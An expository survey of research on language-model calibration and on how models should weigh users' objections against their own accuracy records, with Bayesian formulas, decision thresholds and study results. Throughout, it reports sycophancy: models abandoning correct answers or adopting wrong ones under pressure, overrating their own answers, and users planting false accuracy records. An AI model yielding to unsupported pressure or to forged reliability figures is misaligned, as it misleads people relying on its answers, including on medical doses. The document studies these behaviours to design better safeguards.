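Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *REHEARSE*, had each model play 50 rounds of a game before the real test. In each round the model answered a four-option question from TruthfulQA and stated a confidence *c*. Its score was

30 log₂(4*c*) if right, and 30 log₂(4(1 − *c*)/3) if wrong.

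If the model states 90% confidence, it gains 55 points for a right answer and loses 87 for a wrong one. At 99%, it gains 60 or loses 187. Stating 25%, the chance of guessing right, scores zero either way. The model gets the best expected score by stating its confidence honestly.

The researchers then put a replay of all 50 rounds before every test question. It listed each answer, confidence and score, with running averages and remarks such as "You are currently overconfident." They also asked the model to think step by step. The table separates the two changes, averaging over four models and three question sets (MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and GSM8K):

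| Added to the prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 0.311 | 0.318 | 0.641 |
| Replay of the game | 63% | 0.279 | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 78% | 0.166 | 0.176 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77% | 0.130 | 0.166 | 0.677 |

Most of the improvement came from reasoning. The replay reduced the calibration error by 3 or 4 points whether or not the model reasoned. More history didn't reliably help. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, the calibration error was higher with 100 rounds of history than with 50 (0.382 versus 0.329).

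The scoring formula seems to matter little. Fang and colleagues also tried a rule that adds *c* − 0.25 for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one, and calibration was almost as good. This rule doesn't reward honesty, although they say both do. A model with a 70% chance of being right would maximize its expected score by claiming the highest confidence allowed. The models were probably responding more to the visible mismatch between their confidence and their results, and perhaps to the remarks about overconfidence, than to the incentives.

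The game also used different questions from the test, so the replay records a general habit rather than accuracy in a domain. The replay can worsen calibration where that habit is absent. On GSM8K, gpt-oss-20B was already calibrated to within about 1 point without any additions, and adding only the replay raised its calibration error to 5 points.

### Learning from failed contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether past results change a model's decisions as well as its confidence. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it failed. Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success, with the full record of earlier contracts still in the conversation. They also warned it in the prompt that past failures were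 a sign of overconfidence. The models could solve only half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profits stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially. But Sonnet 3.5 got no better at telling which tasks it could solve, and every model still predicted success more than half the time after failing on half the tasks it could have attempted.

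The models' decisions were roughly rational given these inflated estimates. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its stated chance of success was above some threshold, and declined the rest. The models were risk-averse, so a small drop in confidence could greatly reduce the number of contracts they accepted. If their decisions follow from their estimates, supplying a better estimate should improve the decisions. Barkan and colleagues didn't test this. They also turned off hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before predicting whether they would succeed.

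### Supplying a corrected estimate

In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave the model the estimate. They began with a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can commit to a box or first open one to check it, which multiplies the prize's value by a known factor. If the factor is 0.2 and one box has a 68% chance of holding the prize, the model should commit to that box at once. With the probabilities in the prompt, Qwen3-8B followed the best strategy in 94% of games when it could reason and 20% when it couldn't. Without the probabilities, it did so in only 23% of games, even with reasoning.

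They then gave the model questions from PopQA and let it either answer directly or search first. A search multiplied the reward for a right answer by a factor *γ* between 0.1 and 0.65. The best rule is to search when

*γ* × (chance of being right after a search) ≥ (chance of being right now).

The model's own confidence was a terrible guide to the right-hand side, with a calibration error of 0.618. A curve fitted to graded answers reduced the error to 0.029, and the researchers put the corrected figure in the prompt. (A low calibration error alone doesn't show that the figure distinguished one question from another.)

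| Method | Searched | Accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 23% | 0.226 |
| Always search | 100% | 58% | 0.213 |
| Model decides, without reasoning | 98% | 62% | 0.244 |
| Model decides, with reasoning | 61% | 50% | 0.283 |
| The same, with the corrected figure | 65% | 51% | 0.293 |

The average reward rose only slightly, but the model made better choices about when to search. It searched much more often when the penalty for searching was low and less often when it was high, while the model without the figure adapted only weakly to the penalty.

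The same rule applies to the parent's question. Suppose the model has a 73% chance of giving the right dose now and a 95% chance after looking it up. The lookup is worthwhile unless it reduces the value of a right answer by more than about 23%. The rule gives a wrong answer a value of zero, but a wrong dose can be dangerous, which makes the case for checking even stronger.

Ding and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behavior more likely, can teach this without a supplied accuracy figure. They argue that a model trained for a long time on a set of questions is more likely to memorize particular facts than to recalibrate its beliefs. The reward for a right answer is the same whether the model learned the answer or got better at judging its chances of being right.

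Their experiment with reinforcement learning used another task, in which the model had to load data files without knowing their format. Filenames gave clues to the format, and the model could run tests, which carried small or large penalties, before running its code. The model trained by reinforcement learning alone always tested first, whatever the penalties. When the prompt included format probabilities that a small predictor had estimated from each filename, the trained model varied its approach with the penalties. Its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for reinforcement learning alone, but the difference was not significant at the two settings where running code carried the largest penalty.

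### Who should read the record

A model's estimates of whether its own answers are right may be biased. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They call the difference between the estimates in these two cases "ownership bias".

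Across six open models on MMLU, average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer was presented as the model's own rather than the user's, depending on how the researchers measured it. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points. Calibration was also worse for answers presented as the model's own, and the bias appeared in mathematics and open-ended questions too. When the open models rated all four options of a question in turn, their confidence should have totaled 100%, but it totaled 198% to 315% for answers presented as their own and 135% to 243% for those presented as the user's.

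These tests don't contradict the research on sycophancy, because no user disputed anything in them. A model can overrate its answer when someone asks how sure it is and still abandon that answer when someone objects. Lee found that Qwen3-4B gave up 11.3% of the correct answers it had assigned at least 90% probability.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also did not test whether a model misreads a record about itself. But their results favor separating the answer from its evaluation, as does Blandfort and Pawar's finding that an outside model used a record at least about as well as the model the record described. The evaluator can be the same model that gave the answer. A developer can start a fresh conversation, present the answer to the model as a user's proposal along with the question, and let a controller compare the resulting confidence with the record. The developer would have to fit the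 correction to confidence measured this way, because a curve fitted to the model's confidence in its "own" answers would be wrong by many points.

### Records that users invent

Suppose the parent had written, "You are wrong 60% of the time on this." The figure might come from a hospital's careful test or a test of another model, or it might be made up. A user could also claim that the model is right 99% of the time, to make it less likely to check its answers. If the developer's record and the user's claim both reach the model as ordinary text, the numbers alone don't show which came from the developer.

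Giving a model a false record can be worse than giving it none. In the file-loading task, Ding and colleagues replaced the predictor's probabilities with ones that put 95% on a wrong option, and the average reward fell from 0.269 to 0.203. With equal probabilities for every option, it was 0.251. Noisy estimates also scored 0.251, below the 0.259 of the model trained without any estimates, although Ding and colleagues conclude that even noisy estimates help.

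The system must be able to verify where a figure came from. The record should list the test set, number of questions, model version and date, and should reach the controller through a channel that users can't write to. A digital signature would let software detect a row that someone had altered or pasted in from elsewhere. The system should apply the same check to any accuracy figure in a web page or document that the model retrieves.

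Letting the model judge which claims sound credible is riskier. Shapira and colleagues found that models that follow users less also tend to follow credible sources less, so a model trained to ignore users' percentages might also pay less attention to the developer's percentages.

The model can still look up an answer in response to an unverified figure. If the record shows that the model gets 80% of such questions right, the model can report that figure, ask where the 60% came from, and check the dose anyway. If the parent's hospital really has tested the model, the hospital can submit the marked answers, and the developer can add them to the record after checking the marks.

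Users could also gradually build up a false record if the system counted every objection as a wrong answer. When Yin and colleagues reversed 30% of the marks in the history they gave GPT-5.5, its average error in estimating its accuracy rose from 1 point to 28.5 points. The system should therefore record an objection only after a person or a reliable tool has determined whether the disputed answer was right.

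## Combining the record with evidence about the question in hand

A controller that has looked up a model's record still has to combine it with any evidence it has about the disputed answer. If the model gets 80% of the questions in a domain right and the controller assigns 0.8 to every answer there, that figure is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, like the flat 0.7 in the student's example. With only the record, the controller has to treat all disputed answers in the domain alike.

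### Two ways to improve a Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts that show what is missing:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Sort *N* answers by confidence. Suppose *n*ₖ of them have confidence *p*ₖ, a share *a*ₖ of those are right, and the share right overall is *a*. Then

reliability = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*a*ₖ − *p*ₖ)²

resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*a*ₖ − *a*)²

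uncertainty = *a*(1 − *a*).

"Reliability" is a confusing name here because it is a penalty for poor calibration, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when accuracy varies more across confidence levels.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short explanation of why the parts add up. Reliability is how much the Brier score improves when every confidence is replaced with the true accuracy at that level. Resolution is how much better these corrected confidences score than a constant forecast of the overall accuracy, and uncertainty is the constant forecast's score.

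Take 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and suppose some signal sorts them into two halves with 48 and 32 right:

| Confidence given to the two halves | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.169 | 0.75 |
| 0.96 and 0.64 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.134 | 0.75 |

The system in the second row can distinguish the halves, but it is so overconfident that it scores worse than the constant. Graded answers can correct the overconfidence, as in the third row, but only evidence that varies from answer to answer can raise resolution within a domain. A record adds resolution between domains. When the student's model switched from 0.7 for everything to 0.9 in chemistry and 0.5 in law, its Brier score fell by 0.04, entirely because of higher resolution.

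Siegert warns that the overall average is often too easy a benchmark. A developer testing a new signal should therefore compare it with the domain records, or the signal will score well merely for tracking the subject. High resolution isn't enough by itself either, because a classifier that gets everything backwards has the highest resolution possible (*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, 2026).

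### The odds after a dispute

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) states the Equal Weight View in a form that a controller can use. After learning that an adviser disagrees, a person should be as confident of being right as they would have been in advance, supposing that such a disagreement arose. This advance estimate leaves out the disputed reasoning but includes the circumstances of the disagreement, such as how confident each side was or how much coffee each had drunk. Despite its name, the view doesn't always give both sides equal weight, since someone might treat a friend as an equal in arithmetic but not on euthanasia.

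For a language model, Bayes' rule turns this into

odds of being right = record's odds × P(*E* | right)/P(*E* | wrong) × P(*D* | right)/P(*D* | wrong),

where *E* is the evidence about this answer, *D* is the user's dispute, and odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). To derive it, write the probability that the answer is right, *E* appears and the user objects. Then divide by the same probability for a wrong answer. The rule in this form assumes that, among right answers, users object equally often whatever *E* is, and likewise among wrong ones.

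Shapira and colleagues describe factual sycophancy as a model moving toward the user's belief by more than the evidence justifies. They say Bayes' rule would give the right amount of movement if we knew the model's initial confidence and how informative the user was, but that in conversation we usually don't. An accuracy record and measured dispute rates estimate those two quantities.

Suppose users dispute 10% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. In a domain with a 90% record, 1,000 answers produce 90 disputes of right answers and 50 of wrong ones, so a disputed answer has a 90/140 chance of being right. Now add evidence twice as likely to appear with a right answer as with a wrong one:

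| Record | Starting odds | After the dispute | With the item evidence too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 1.8 (64%) | 3.6 (78%) |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.3 (23%) | 0.6 (37.5%) |

After the same words from the same user, one answer is probably right and the other is probably wrong. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) prove the related result that if consulting a source helps a model on questions where it is weak and hurts it on questions where it is strong, no rule based only on the source can be optimal.

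Someone other than the model has to grade the answers used to calculate the dispute rates, just as Anton couldn't measure his reliability by counting every dose he was sure of as correct. If the model graded its own disputes, the rates would show that users are usually wrong, even if they were usually right.

### How much a real objection counts

Those dispute rates are invented, and real objections seem to be much weaker evidence of an error. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten datasets of people judging cases such as skin lesions and possible deepfakes with an AI's help. The AI was right 77% of the time. People's own judgments conflicted with a correct AI answer in 21% of all cases and with a wrong one in 13%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice that was right 75% of the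 time. They overrode it in 30.5% of trials, and more than two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, studied actual chatbot conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user believed. A language model judged whether the assistant's position was correct. The table converts all these figures into dispute rates and applies them to the two records:

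| Who disagreed | Right answers disputed | Wrong answers disputed | 90% becomes | 60% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in Berger and colleagues' datasets | 27% | 57% | 81% | 42% |
| Car buyers in Mishra and colleagues' experiment | 28% | 39% | 87% | 52% |
| Chatbot users, after a challenge | 19% | 24% | 88% | 55% |
| Chatbot users, after an endorsement | 7% | 12% | 84% | 47% |
| A GPT model simulating those users, after a challenge | 21% | 49% | 80% | 39% |

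The participants in the first two rows had to decide every case and never told a model that it was wrong, so those rows don't quite measure pushback. Huang's figures are closer to the student's situation but less certain. In a smaller set of challenges, with a second language model judging correctness, real users disputed 14% of correct answers and 27% of incorrect ones. None of the figures for people is close to the invented ratio of one to five.

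The simulated user objected mainly when the assistant was wrong. Real people dispute correct answers more often, so a controller that developers tuned on the simulated user would yield to them too easily. Dispute rates probably also differ by domain, since a pharmacist may notice a wrong dose but few readers would recognize an invented court case.

### When the model is wrong, the user may be too

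At 23%, the model's answer is probably wrong, but the user's alternative may be wrong too. Suppose the alternative is correct in 70% of the cases where the model is wrong. Its chance of being correct is then 0.77 × 0.7, or about 54%, and the chance that both answers are wrong is about 23%. But on a yes-or-no question, the user's alternative is correct whenever the model's answer is wrong.

The alternative itself can also be informative. In Kawada and Kellis's account, a Bayesian comparing a proposed answer with another one should multiply the odds in favor of the proposal by

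*r* / ((1 − *r*)*e*),

where *r* is how often the source's proposals are right and *e* is the chance that the source, when mistaken, would give this particular answer. If a parent's proposals are right half the time, and 30% of their mistakes would be a misplaced decimal point, a dose ten times the model's figure has a ratio of only 3.3. A dose that accounts for just 1% of their mistakes has a ratio of 100. An answer that people rarely reach by accident is therefore much better evidence than a popular misconception.

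### Holding, yielding or checking

The right response also depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer is right, *H* the cost of defending a wrong answer, *G* the cost of giving up a right one, and *C* the cost of a check that always reveals the truth. The expected costs are

- (1 − *p*)*H* for holding firm,
- *pG* for withdrawing the answer,
- *C* for checking.

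Holding is cheaper than checking when *p* is above 1 − *C*/*H*, and withdrawing is cheaper than checking when *p* is below *C*/*G*. Between those thresholds the model should check. If *C* is more than *HG*/(*H* + *G*), checking is never worthwhile, and the model should hold whenever *p* is above *H*/(*H* + *G*). Here are some illustrative costs:

| Disputed answer | *H* | *G* | *C* | Hold above | Withdraw below |
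|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film's release date | 5 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 25% |
| A citation for a court filing | 20 | 5 | 1 | 95% | 20% |
| A child's dose | 200 | 50 | 1 | 99.5% | 2% |

With the invented dispute rates, a disputed answer from the 90% domain has a 64% chance of being right, so the model should check it in all three cases. A disputed release date has a 23% chance of being right, so the model should withdraw it. Adopting the user's date instead would have an expected loss of 0.23 × 4 for abandoning a right answer plus 0.23 × 5 for stating another wrong one, or about 2.1, which is twice the loss from looking it up. So the model can admit that its date is probably wrong, but it shouldn't endorse the user's without checking.

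These thresholds are a simple case of *three-way decision theory*, which uses the penalties for errors to set when to accept, reject or defer. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) used it to decide whether a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalty was 20 for executing an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking carried a penalty of 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. If every instruction were either clear or unsafe, the robot would execute above a 95% chance that the instruction was clear, refuse below 40% and ask in between.

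In written tests on household instructions, with three small models, this rule had an average penalty of 0.28 per instruction. Simpler approaches, including a prompt that told the model the penalties, averaged 0.57 to 0.83. In two new settings, the rule had a significantly lower penalty in only half the comparisons. Derner also tried a version that used only a vote among ten sampled answers. For two of six model configurations, that version never executed a clear instruction, because the votes were usually unanimous and a single threshold decided all the unanimous cases the same way. A controller that used only a domain rate would have the same problem, because it would give the same response to every question in the domain.

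Few checks are certain. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) treats the choice as one among several verifiers that differ in cost and accuracy, with a perfect but most expensive check as a fallback. The result of an imperfect check is more evidence about the item. Suppose a search confirms 90% of right release dates and 20% of wrong ones. Starting from 64%, a confirmation raises the chance that the answer is right to 89% and a failure lowers it to 18%, so the model would hold its answer after a confirmation and withdraw it after a failure. The search lowers the expected cost of mistakes from 1.79 to 0.61, and this reduction of 1.18 is slightly more than the search costs. If both results led to the same response, the search would be wasted. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same comparison of benefit and cost to decide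 when an AI agent should ask its user a question. This method matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds in four kinds of task.

A check also has to add new information. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) found that an extra turn without information didn't change a model's unsupported claims, but evidence that settled the question did.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a model is right on 90% of chemistry questions and, for that reason, gives nearly every chemistry answer a confidence of 0.9. If a controller multiplies the 9-to-1 odds from the record by the 9-to-1 odds from the confidence, it gets 81 to 1, or about 99%. But both figures reflect the same fact, so the probability that an answer is correct is still 90%.

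To use confidence as evidence about a particular question, the controller has to compare how often right and wrong answers in the domain have that level of confidence. Suppose 540 of 900 right chemistry answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones have confidence above 0.95. The likelihood ratio is 60%/30%, or 2, so confidence above 0.95 raises the odds that a chemistry answer is right from 9:1 to 18:1. This is a probability of about 95%, which matches the share of those 570 high-confidence answers that are right.

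With several signals, it is easier to fit everything together. *Logistic regression* estimates

log odds of being right = *b*₀ + *b*₁(log odds from the record) + *b*₂(log odds from confidence) + *b*₃(result of a check) + …

from graded examples. If the model's confidence already reflects its domain, the weight on the record, *b*₁, shrinks toward zero. Derner combined the sampled votes with separate scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk in this way. Ideally, the examples would be disputed answers, because users may object more often when an answer hedges, and then the hedge and the objection aren't independent. A developer with few graded disputes could fit the regression on ordinary answers and apply a measured dispute ratio afterwards.

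A related mistake is to correct only the model's initial confidence. Suppose a model is 90% confident and drops to 80% after an objection, but its record shows it should have started at 60%. Replacing only the first number would make the objection seem to *raise* confidence from 60% to 80%. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) found that correcting only the initial belief can make a model's beliefs less consistent, so it carries the correction through by scaling the odds. In this example, the objection cut the odds from 9 to 4. The same proportional cut reduces the corrected odds from 1.5 to 0.67, which is a confidence of 40%.

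The order of the evidence can also affect the result. Wilson, in *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity*, criticizes Elga's framework because a person can reach a different result by learning of the disagreement before other evidence rather than after it. Multiplying fixed likelihood ratios gives the same answer in any order. A language model that reads the evidence as text may not combine it this way, since Kawada and Kellis found that models gave their own initial leanings only 20% to 65% of the weight Bayes' rule requires. This is another reason to have separate software do the calculation.

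### When the user gives a reason

Ma and colleagues distinguish *pressure* messages, in which the user disagrees without giving new information, from *evidence* messages, in which the user gives information relevant to the question. A pressure message such as "That is wrong" is informative only because users object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Repeating it adds almost no information, because a user who has objected once is likely to object again whether or not the answer is right.

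When a user gives a reason for disputing an answer, the controller can examine that reason. Suppose users quote a specific passage from a drug's label against 1% of right doses and 20% of wrong ones. The ratio is then 0.05, which lowers the probability that the dose is right from 90% to 31%, or from 60% to 7%, depending on the model's record. The controller shouldn't also multiply by the ordinary dispute ratio, because that would count the same message twice. If it can find the label and confirm the passage, it no longer needs to rely on how often such quotations are accurate, and the record may hardly matter.

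An objection with a bad reason can be weaker evidence than one with no reason. If the parent writes that 10 times 18 is 160, that mistake explains why they would object even if the dose were correct. An absurd answer, like the $450 share of the restaurant bill, is also weak evidence. On Elga's view, the friend who hears it can dismiss it because, before doing the sum, they would have expected to be right in most disagreements where the other person's answer looked absurd. But if each friend finds the other's answer absurd, and each has been wrong in about half of such disputes before, they are equally likely to be right.

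### Does a good record make a model stubborn?

A model that relies on its record will hold its answers most firmly in the domains where it is usually right, including the few answers there that are wrong. In the 90% domain, with the invented dispute rates, users dispute 50 wrong answers for every 1,000 answers the model gives. A model that held firm because of its record would defend all 50, even though pushback could have corrected them.

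Part of the reply is that the record is only a starting point. At those dispute rates, the user's objection lowers the probability that the answer is correct from 90% to 64%, which is too low for the model to hold its answer in any of the three cases above. But at the rates measured for real users, the probability stays above 80%, so the model would hold its answer on every disputed release date in the domain.

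The rest of the reply depends on item evidence. Suppose a signal is positive for 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and the model holds when it is positive and checks when it is negative. Among the 140 disputed answers, the outcome would be:

| Signal positive for | Right answers held | Wrong answers held | Answers checked | Errors the check finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of right, 30% of wrong | 54 | 15 | 71 | 35 |
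| 90% of right, 10% of wrong | 81 | 5 | 54 | 45 |

Evidence about the particular question therefore answers the objection only as far as it separates right answers from wrong ones. With the weaker signal, the model still defends 15 errors. The hardest cases are the mistakes a model repeats every time, because the user's disagreement may be the only sign of an error. A developer should therefore send a random sample of the disputes in which the model would otherwise hold its answer to an outside check, which would catch some of these errors and measure how common they are.

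## How models respond to stated reliability

A developer who has measured how often users dispute right and wrong answers can either do the odds calculation in separate software or put the figures in the prompt and let the model weigh them. The second option works only if models give a stated reliability roughly the right weight. Several experiments test this, but nearly all state an adviser's reliability rather than the model's own.

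### Track records and titles

Shapira and colleagues took MMLU-Pro questions that four frontier models had answered correctly and added a claim that a particular wrong option was right. In one version, they also stated what percentage of previous questions the claim's source had been correct on. The models adopted the wrong option more often as this percentage rose, so they use such a figure when answering.

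Titles have a similar effect. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, attributed answers to people of four ranks in each of several professions and tested 11 models. A small DeepSeek model scored 54% on a set of medical exam questions. When a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, its accuracy fell by 2 points, and when a board-certified physician did, it fell by 36. The physician's errors also made the model more confident. (The researchers read the answers directly from the models' probabilities, so even the reasoning models had no chance to reason.)

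Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, used yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt that was meant to settle it. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant, a specialist in the field, disagreed. The table shows how often the models reversed their answers under three descriptions of the specialist:

| Model | Stated track record | No comment on reliability | "May be wrong" |
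|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 15.2% | 13.6% | 9.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 12.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.8% | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.2% | 7.4% | 2.2% |

Every model moved in the right direction, although the increase from adding a track record was statistically significant for only two of them.

A model can move in the right direction and still lose accuracy. Tang and Lin rearrange Lee's break-even rule into a ratio. If a share *a* of first answers is right, a model must reverse wrong answers more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as often as right ones to gain accuracy. In a test where the specialist also gave a short argument, GPT-4o-mini started at 91.8% accuracy, so it needed a ratio above 11. It reversed 70.0% of its wrong answers and 27.7% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.5, and lost nearly 20 points of accuracy.

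### Resisting users and resisting corrections

Shapira and colleagues also compared how often models accepted the same suggestion from a user and from a source the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. For half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time when it came from the user and 27% of the time when it came from the trustworthy source. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%.

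Opus 5 would look far better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone. But it also rejected most suggestions from good sources, including correct ones, and its adoption rate rose by only 6 points when the source improved. Sonnet 5 adopts suggestions too readily, but its adoption rate depended more on the source, rising by 20 points.

Opus 5 might simply have held its first answers more firmly against everyone. To control for this, Shapira and colleagues instructed each model to resist users' unsupported opinions. The instructions mentioned only users, but they also made the models adopt fewer suggestions from trustworthy sources. Across the frontier models, the reductions for users and for trustworthy sources had a correlation of 0.87.

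The researchers then looked for a cause in two small open models by setting 1,000 of the models' billions of weights to zero. They chose these weights using only examples of sycophancy. The models then accepted fewer mistakes from users, but also fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their general performance hardly changed. When the researchers selected weights using only examples with reliable sources, about a third matched the original set, compared with 70% to 85% when they used fresh examples of sycophancy. This suggests that sycophancy and deference to reliable sources depend on some of the same weights, but not all.

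A prompt that tells a model it is usually right about chemistry might act like one of these instructions, making the model reject good objections as well as bad ones. A developer who tests an accuracy record in a prompt should therefore count how often the model rejects a valid correction as well as how often it keeps a right answer.

### Checking the size of the response

Neither experiment shows how far a model *should* move. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared models' responses with Bayes' rule. They tested three open models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, adding a sentence such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)" to four-option questions. They let the models reason and sampled up to 500 answers per question to estimate the probability of each option. In Qwen and Gemma, the dog's opinion typically multiplied the odds of the suggested answer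 by seven or more, and a friend's opinion had about the same effect.

For Qwen and Gemma, they also replaced the dog with a predictor of stated accuracy *r* that, when wrong, was equally likely to pick any of the three wrong options. It names a given option with probability *r* if that option is right and (1 − *r*)/3 if another one is. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of the suggested option by

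3*r*/(1 − *r*).

| Stated accuracy | Correct multiplier | A 50% option should become |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 | 14% |
| 25% (chance) | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 95% | 57 | 98% |

As the predictor's stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, the multiplier should grow about 360-fold, but it grew about fourfold in Qwen and 1.5-fold in Gemma. Both models moved toward the suggested option even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which makes the suggestion uninformative, or 0%, which rules the option out. They also moved slightly toward suggestions from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

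The models could move away from an option when the prompt ruled it out directly. When a professor said "the answer is not (X)", the odds the models gave that option typically fell by a factor of about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. But they failed to work out what a low reliability percentage implied. Larger models may do much better. Shapira and colleagues tested frontier models but didn't compare them with Bayes' rule.

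Guo and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible. They trained a tiny network on an artificial task and rewarded it equally for following an informative source and a useless one. It learned to follow both, though it followed the informative one more. If developers reward chatbots for agreeing with people regardless of how reliable those people are, the chatbots could similarly learn to follow unreliable people.

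### An adviser that didn't exist

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the case of a disputed answer in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked models which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and measured each model's confidence from its answer probabilities. In a second turn, they told the model that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer, the opposite answer, or an answer they didn't reveal. This other model was fictitious, so the researchers could pair any advice with any accuracy. In that turn, they either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx".

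On a two-option question, a Bayesian should switch when the adviser's accuracy is higher than their own confidence. Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, switched far too readily when it couldn't see its first answer:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if its confidence is below | Mostly switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

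An adviser with a stated accuracy of 50% is no better than a coin flip, yet its advice could make the model abandon an answer in which it had 75% confidence. Across all the stated accuracies, opposing advice changed the model's confidence by 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. For agreeing advice, the ratio was 1.095, close to the correct value of 1.

After opposing advice, the model switched answers in 39% of cases when it could see its original answer, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. Seeing its answer without any advice left the model 21 points too confident. After allowing for this error, the researchers found that the model still overreacted to the advice by a factor of about 2. The two errors partly canceled out, so after opposing advice its confidence in a visible answer was only about 9 points too high on average. With the answer hidden, it was 30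 points too low.

Judging an answer in a fresh conversation, where the model doesn't see the answer as its own, removes the inflated confidence. But if that conversation includes the user's objection, inflated confidence no longer offsets the model's overreaction to it. It would be safer to leave the objection out and have software apply the measured dispute rates afterwards. GPT-4o showed the same two errors, but these are old models, and the task needed only one kind of factual recall.

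### The weight on the model's own answer

Kawada and Kellis offer a more exact account of what goes wrong when a model receives a suggestion. They tested 12 open models in more than ten million trials, measuring the probability of each possible answer before and after the suggestion. Their model of the change is

final log odds = *w* × initial log odds + pull of the suggestion.

The odds compare the suggested answer with another one, such as the model's own. A Bayesian has *w* = 1, because learning an adviser's opinion doesn't cancel the information the model already had. A lower *w* means the model discounts its earlier view merely because it received a suggestion, before accounting for how reliable that suggestion is.

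On arithmetic, the nine models tested had weights between 0.20 and 0.65. If the student's model favors its own answer over the student's by 9 to 1, a weight of 0.4 shrinks those odds to 9^0.4, or about 2.4 to 1, and the student's suggestion then lowers them further. The models discounted their own odds more when the suggestion looked like the output of a tool, with weights from 0 to 0.44, compared with 0.30 to 0.85 for a user's message.

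This kind of discount would help explain why Gemma overreacted to opposition but not to agreement. It lowers confidence in the model's answer whether the adviser agrees or disagrees, so it strengthens the effect of opposing advice and weakens the effect of agreeing advice.

But Guo and colleagues found no such discount. In their three models, the equivalent of *w* was between about 0.92 and 1.09, and all the error came from the pull of the suggestion. Their models reasoned before answering, whereas Kawada and Kellis estimated *w* from the probabilities at the point where the answer appears. Reasoning may therefore restore some of the lost weight. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

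Kawada and Kellis also found that a model may adopt a suggestion even when it can identify the suggestion as wrong. They gave the models logic problems with a proposed solution and asked in a separate trial whether the solution was valid. When the same solutions were presented as suggestions, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had correctly rejected. A model might similarly repeat its accuracy record without error and then fail to use it when a user objects.

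### Why the same adviser helps one model and harms another

A weak model has little accuracy to lose by using an adviser's suggestions. In Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, even a wrong suggestion could help if it was close to the right answer, because it also made nearby values more likely. On problems that models almost never solved alone, such a suggestion raised their accuracy from 0.4% to 15.6%. On easier problems, it lowered accuracy from 76% to 22% in one case and from 100% to 41% in another.

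Let *G* be the model's accuracy without advice, *R* its accuracy after a right suggestion, and *W* its accuracy after a wrong one. An adviser who is right with probability *r* leaves the model with an accuracy of *rR* + (1 − *r*)*W*. Provided that right suggestions help more than wrong ones, this beats *G* when

*r* > (*G* − *W*)/(*R* − *W*).

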